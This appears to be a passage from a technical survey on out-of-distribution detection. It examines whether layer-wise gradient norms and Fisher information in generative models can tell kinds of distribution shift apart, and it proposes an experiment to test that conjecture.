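The plain trace does worse than energy on all four out-distributions, consistent with Igoe and colleagues' objection. The sum does about as well as ViM, which is also a sum of this kind. Fisher information here mainly explains why such sums work, and the finished detector needs no gradients. The detector uses only the last layer, so it does not test whether earlier layers carry different information.

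### Since the 2024 paper

Dauncey and colleagues published their paper in 2024, but the October 2024 blog post describes the work as about two and a half years old, which dates the experiments to around the spring of 2022. The comparison uses models and rival detectors from that period, so the results do not show how layer-wise gradient norms compare with the best methods of 2026.

The same post suggests a way to drop the identity approximation. If one estimates $F$ from a limited number of sample gradients, one can use a formula for updating inverse matrices to compute $g^\top F^{-1} g$ from inner products between gradients, without storing $F$. The post leaves open whether the extra computation would improve detection.

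For diffusion models, *SCOPED* (2025) combines two other quantities, the length of the score and its curvature, into a single statistic. Here "score" means the derivative of the log-density with respect to the *image*, not the parameters. The proof of coordinate invariance does not cover this derivative, because the volume term depends on the image. The method needs about a tenth as many network evaluations as competing diffusion-based detectors, and it chooses its noise level using only in-distribution data. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, it achieved competitive or better AUROCs, but how well it separated P from Q again depended strongly on which datasets were used as P and Q.

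## Can layer-wise statistics tell one kind of shift from another?

The detector of Dauncey and colleagues measures an input at every layer of a generative model but combines the measurements into a single OOD score. In *Per-Sample Gradients Show What Your Generative Model Knows* (October 2024), Sam Dauncey suggests using the measurements separately. Dauncey reasons that different layers handle different features, so the Fisher information of each layer should detect a different kind of out-distribution. The paper lists this as an idea for future research, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since.

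If the conjecture is right, a detector could identify the kind of shift as well as detect that one has occurred. The operator of a wildlife camera would then know whether to clean the lens or add a species to the classifier's list.

A layer's Fisher information matrix is the same for every image, so testing the conjecture requires examining each layer's gradient norm before the detector sums the norms.

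The 2024 paper contains one observation of this kind. Dauncey and colleagues plotted the norms at two randomly chosen layers of a model trained on celebrity faces, using batches of five images. Among batches with similar norms at one layer, face batches had the lowest norms at the other, CIFAR-10 batches had higher norms, and ImageNet32 batches had the highest. The norms at two layers together can therefore give some indication of which dataset a batch came from. But the datasets differ in content, variety and processing, so the plot does not show which of these differences affects the norm at either layer.

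### Two parameters as two "layers"

A model with two parameters shows why the idea could work. Let P be $N(0,1)$, and treat the mean $\mu$ and the logarithm of the standard deviation, $\log\sigma$, as two layers with one parameter each. For a batch of $n$ inputs, the Fisher statistics of the two layers are

$$T_\mu = n\,\bar{x}^2 \qquad\qquad T_\sigma = \frac{n}{2}\left(\overline{x^2} - 1\right)^2$$

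where a bar denotes an average over the batch. The table gives the average value of each statistic for three sources of inputs.

| Source | $T_\mu$, batch of 100 | $T_\sigma$, batch of 100 | $T_\mu$, one input | $T_\sigma$, one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$, no shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $N(0.5,1)$, mean moved | 26 | 4.6 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| $N(0,0.5^2)$, spread halved | 0.25 | 28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

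With batches of 100, the larger statistic identifies the shift almost every time. But a shift in the mean can also raise $T_\sigma$, because moving the mean to 0.5 raises the average of $x^2$ from 1 to 1.25, just as a larger $\sigma$ would. As a result, $T_\sigma$ exceeds 3.84, the usual limit for a 5% false alarm rate, in about two out of five batches from $N(0.5,1)$. Someone who looked only at $T_\sigma$ would often wrongly conclude that the spread had changed.

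A single input gives far less information about the kind of shift, because both statistics then depend only on $x^2$. $T_\sigma$ equals $(T_\mu - 1)^2/2$, so it adds no information to $T_\mu$. An input of 0.5 gives $T_\mu = 0.25$ and $T_\sigma = 0.28$. These values resemble the bottom row of the table, but $N(0,0.5^2)$ produces inputs at this distance from zero only 1.5 times as often as $N(0.5,1)$ does.

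Layers with thousands of parameters are not tied together so rigidly, and even one image could produce an informative pattern. But in experiments by Dauncey and colleagues, using batches of five instead of single images greatly improved detection. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against celebrity faces rose from 0.516 to 0.953. For the ImageNet32 model, it rose from 0.300 to 0.851. Identifying the kind of shift is harder than detecting a shift and will probably need batches at least as large. A batch helps only if its images share the same shift, which a builder cannot assume.

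Squaring also discards the direction of a change. If the spread grows to 1.32 instead of shrinking to 0.5, a batch of 100 gives averages of about 1.7 and 31, which is close to the pattern for halved spread. The sign of the gradient for $\log\sigma$ would distinguish the two changes. In a layer with thousands of parameters, the direction of the average gradient contains much more information than its length, but a layer-wise norm keeps only the length.

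### Which layers need retraining after a shift?

Research on repairing networks offers indirect support for the conjecture. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained image classifiers on one dataset and then retrained them on a small labeled sample from a changed one. They retrained either the whole network or a single part of it, leaving the other parts frozen. The best part to retrain depended on the kind of change:

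| Change | Best part to retrain | Accuracy before | All layers retrained | Best part retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| Same classes, different members (such as other vegetables) | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 with its labels reversed | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |

A two-layer network that computes $v^\top\phi(Bx)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU, shows why. If a corruption replaces every input $x$ by $Ax$ for an invertible matrix $A$, changing the first layer to $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly. Changing only the last layer may not be enough, because the old first layer can lose information about the changed inputs. If the inputs stay the same but every correct output is multiplied by $t$, changing the last layer to $tv$ makes the network's outputs correct again. Changing only the first layer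 may not be enough in this case. For example, if $t$ is $-1$ and $v$ has only positive entries, no choice of $B$ can produce the negative outputs that are now correct.

Naturally occurring shifts followed a similar pattern. On tissue images from new hospitals, which differ in lighting, retraining only the first layer of a CLIP network gave 95.6% accuracy, while retraining the last three gave 87.5%. On satellite photographs from other regions and years, retraining the first layer gave 36.0% and retraining the last three gave 44.9%.

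Lee, Chen and colleagues also damaged a CIFAR-10 network directly by adding noise to the weights of one part. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining only the last layer gave 33.7%. Retraining an undamaged part sometimes worked too. When the noise was in the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well (92.0%) as retraining the last layer itself (91.8%).

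One of their methods for choosing layers automatically resembles a layer-wise gradient norm. It divides the gradient norm for each group of weights by the norm of the weights, and gives groups with a larger ratio a higher learning rate. In the experiments with added noise, this ratio was consistently higher in the damaged part than elsewhere. A gradient norm can therefore show where in a network a problem lies, at least when the problem was deliberately introduced in one part.

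But the method uses the gradient of the classification error, which requires correct labels for the new images, and a detector doesn't have them. In the experiment with reversed labels, the images are ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so no statistic computed from the images alone can reveal the change. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) tested how well ten measures distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on inputs, using 202 pairs of datasets. The only two that separated them perfectly both estimate how much knowing the label helps identify which dataset a sample came from once the input is known. None of the others had an AUC above 0.90.

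The repair experiments also don't test semantic shift as defined earlier, since all the new images belong to classes the network already knows. They suggest that corruptions mainly concern early layers, but provide no direct evidence about which layers a new class would show up in. The best layer to retrain also may not be the one where a shift is easiest to detect. Retraining the first block can restore accuracy on blurred images even if the blur changes the features of every later block.

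### Fisher information as a guide to adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a network keeps learning from unlabeled images while it is in use. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Auto-Weighting for Non-Stationary Test-Time Adaptation*, use Fisher information to decide how fast each layer of a classifier should learn:

1. For each batch, compute log-likelihood gradients from the network's own predictions.
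2. Estimate a Fisher matrix for each layer from these gradients and add it to the matrices from earlier batches.
3. Take the square root of the sum of each matrix's diagonal entries, and rescale the results so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1.
4. Multiply each layer's learning rate by its result, so that some layers hardly change.

The sum of the diagonal entries is the average squared length of the layer's gradient, so the method applies something like a layer-wise gradient norm to a classifier. The resulting profiles are the closest thing to a direct test of the conjecture. The largest weights were concentrated in the first layers under strong defocus blur, but were spread more evenly over the network under strong Gaussian noise. Both corruptions produced higher unscaled weights than ordinary CIFAR-10 images did.

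This evidence is encouraging but thin. Park and colleagues plotted profiles for only two corruptions, both of them covariate shifts, and did not try to identify an unknown corruption from its profile. The profiles also differed between networks.

The adaptation results do not establish whether layer-wise statistics can tell one kind of shift from another. The table gives the networks' classification errors on 15 severe corruptions, presented one after another. "Relative gradient norms" is the method of Lee, Chen and colleagues.

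| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 46.4% | 82.0% |
| Relative gradient norms | 18.1% | 33.2% | 62.2% |
| Fisher weights, basic training objective | 17.2% | 32.3% | 62.4% |
| Fisher weights, full method | 15.7% | 30.9% | 60.1% |

The full method adds a second training objective that rewards the network for making the same prediction for an image and an altered copy of it. Without it, Fisher weights outperform relative gradient norms by less than one percentage point on two datasets and do slightly worse on the third.

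Another comparison by Park and colleagues gives some evidence against the conjecture. On CIFAR-10, Fisher weights based only on the current batch led to an error of 16.4%, slightly worse than the 15.7% for weights accumulated over all the corruptions so far. If the benefit came from matching the layers to the current corruption, the current-batch weights should have done better. One batch may be too small for a stable estimate, but the result shows that Fisher weights can work well even when they mix several shifts.

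Other research on adaptation suggests that no single layer is the correct one to adapt for a given shift. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that the best layers to adapt depend on both the shift and the training objective, and that they are hard to identify at test time. *FIESTA* (2025), a method for recognizing facial expressions, uses Fisher information to find and update the parameters that matter most to the network's original performance, so its success would be little evidence of which layers respond to which shift.

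### Naming shifts with a diffusion model

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do try to identify the kind of shift, using a diffusion model instead of Fisher information. Their method, DISC, adds different amounts of noise to an image, lets the model remove the noise, and compares the images before and after. It compares pixel values, local structure, texture and the features of another network. DISC keeps a separate number for each comparison at each noise level, with 10 levels for ImageNet and 20 for CIFAR-10.

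A small classifier then learns from labeled examples to identify which of five out-distributions an image came from. With CIFAR-10 as P, these were adversarial examples, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and handwritten digits. With ImageNet as P, they were CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and three variants of ImageNet: unusual photographs of known classes, new classes, and corrupted images. The table compares DISC with ten ordinary detectors, such as confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance.

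| Numbers given to the classifier | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 as P | Accuracy, ImageNet as P |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary OOD score alone | 0.529 | 0.235 |
| All ten ordinary OOD scores together | 0.708 | 0.337 |
| DISC | 0.713 | 0.620 |

Guessing among five sources would give 0.2. The source is clearly easier to identify from several numbers than from one. On CIFAR-10, however, DISC's lead over the ten combined OOD scores is smaller than the variation between runs (0.018), so any varied set of measurements may be enough there. On ImageNet the lead is large, partly because most of the ordinary detectors hardly detected these images, with average AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, which left little information to combine.

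The experiment tests whether a classifier can recognize datasets, which is easier than recognizing kinds of shift. CIFAR-10 images are smaller than the 64-by-64-pixel images used for ImageNet, so they presumably had to be enlarged, which leaves them unusually smooth. A texture measure alone detected them with an AUROC of 0.956. A classifier can therefore identify CIFAR-10 by its smoothness without learning anything about new classes in general.

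Jaziri and colleagues also tested how much the measures and the noise levels each contribute on ImageNet. With all the measures, accuracy was 0.568 at the best single noise level, compared with 0.606 for all noise levels in the same test. With all noise levels but only one measure, the best accuracy among the four measures they report was 0.503. Using several measures therefore mattered more than using several noise levels. Noise levels are not layers, but this result gives some reason to doubt the conjecture, because layer-wise gradient norms apply a single measure at many layers. Several statistics per layer, perhaps including the direction of the gradient, might work better.

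### Why the pattern may be hard to read

In the two-parameter model, each statistic responds mainly to its own change. A deep network mixes the responses much more. A layer's gradient norm depends on its input features, which reflect any change in earlier layers, and on the error signal from the layers above, which reflects changes in later ones. For example, if a network consists of ReLU layers without offsets, doubling an image's contrast by doubling every input value also doubles the features at every layer. Their contribution to the squared norm then quadruples throughout the network, so a change in the pixels would not be confined to the statistics of early layers.

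Dauncey and colleagues found a strong correlation between the norms of adjacent layers, so the 1,353 layers in their Glow model probably provide far fewer separate measurements. Someone building a detector could group neighboring layers before interpreting the pattern.

The existing detector then sums the statistics over the layers, which removes the pattern. In the two-parameter example, the total is about 31 when the mean moves and about 28 when the spread halves, so someone who sees only the total can tell that something has changed but little about what. Keeping the statistics separate avoids this loss, but the impossibility proof still applies.

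Statistics from the layers of a real network are also harder to interpret. In the example, a high $T_\mu$ has a clear meaning because $\mu$ is the mean. Nobody knows in advance what a high norm at layer 700 means, and the answer may not carry over to another network. *Fisher-IRG* (2026) used Fisher information to separate changes that affect the meaning of an input from changes that do not. Its advantage over a method based on ordinary covariance appeared at different depths in different architectures, and it found no universal "Fisher layer".

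Someone therefore has to show the detector labeled examples of blur, noise and new classes, and record the pattern for each. These examples are proxy out-distributions, so the builder is again choosing Q, now once for each type of shift. Clustering unlabeled images only partly avoids the need for labels. When Jaziri and colleagues tried it, they had to specify the number of clusters, and someone would still have to look at each cluster to name it. Accuracy also fell to 0.478 on ImageNet.

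A detector that chooses from a list of known shifts will give an unlisted shift the label of the listed one it most resembles, just as a classifier assigns an input from an unknown class to one of its known classes. In the two-parameter example, a detector with only the labels "mean moved" and "spread halved" would label the wider distribution "spread halved".

### An experiment that would decide

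A convincing test needs different kinds of shift that are otherwise as similar as possible. A researcher could train a generative model on half the classes of a large photo collection and use the other half as new classes, so that both halves would come from similar cameras and have gone through the same processing. For covariate shift, the researcher could corrupt held-out photographs of the training classes. The 15 corruptions that Park and colleagues used come in five degrees of severity. New classes can also be graded, from close relatives of the training classes to unrelated objects.

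The grades matter because a classifier might tell the shifts apart by their strength rather than their kind. If the blur were severe and the new classes subtle, it could separate the two by the overall size of the gradients. The researcher should therefore choose grades at which the summed OOD score detects both kinds equally well, for instance with an AUROC of 0.8. Any remaining ability to tell them apart must then come from the pattern across layers.

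A classifier that names the kind of shift should be tested on types of shift that were left out of its training data. For example, it could learn "covariate shift" from blur, fog and contrast and "semantic shift" from new animals, and then be tested on noise and new vehicles. Entire groups should be left out, since a classifier that has seen one kind of random noise will probably recognize another. If it succeeds only on the types it has seen, the layer-wise statistics can identify particular shifts but don't provide a general way to tell the kinds apart.

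If different layers detect different out-distributions, as the conjecture holds, then some layers should detect blur better than new classes of equal difficulty, and others should do the reverse. Overall accuracy cannot test this, but leaving out each group of layers in turn can, because each omission should harm the detection of different shifts. Retraining the model from another random start should produce the same division. If the order of shifts from easiest to hardest to detect is the same for every group of layers, the conjecture is wrong for that model, however well the combined norms perform.

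Finally, the researcher should give an identical classifier the same number of plain feature statistics from the same layers. Using features alone, Karmacharya and colleagues saw corrupted images cluster by type in a classifier's early layers, so a pattern across layers is not evidence for Fisher information in particular. Features also take less computation. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) shows that Fisher information differs between the layers of language models, but it chooses which layers to retrain by how similar each layer's output is to its input, which takes only a forward pass.

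The researcher should run all of this with single images, batches of five, batches of 100, and batches that mix several shifts. If gradient norms identify held-out shifts more accurately than features do, Fisher information adds something the features don't readily provide. If both work equally well, Dauncey would be right about the layers, but a builder would have no reason to compute the gradients.
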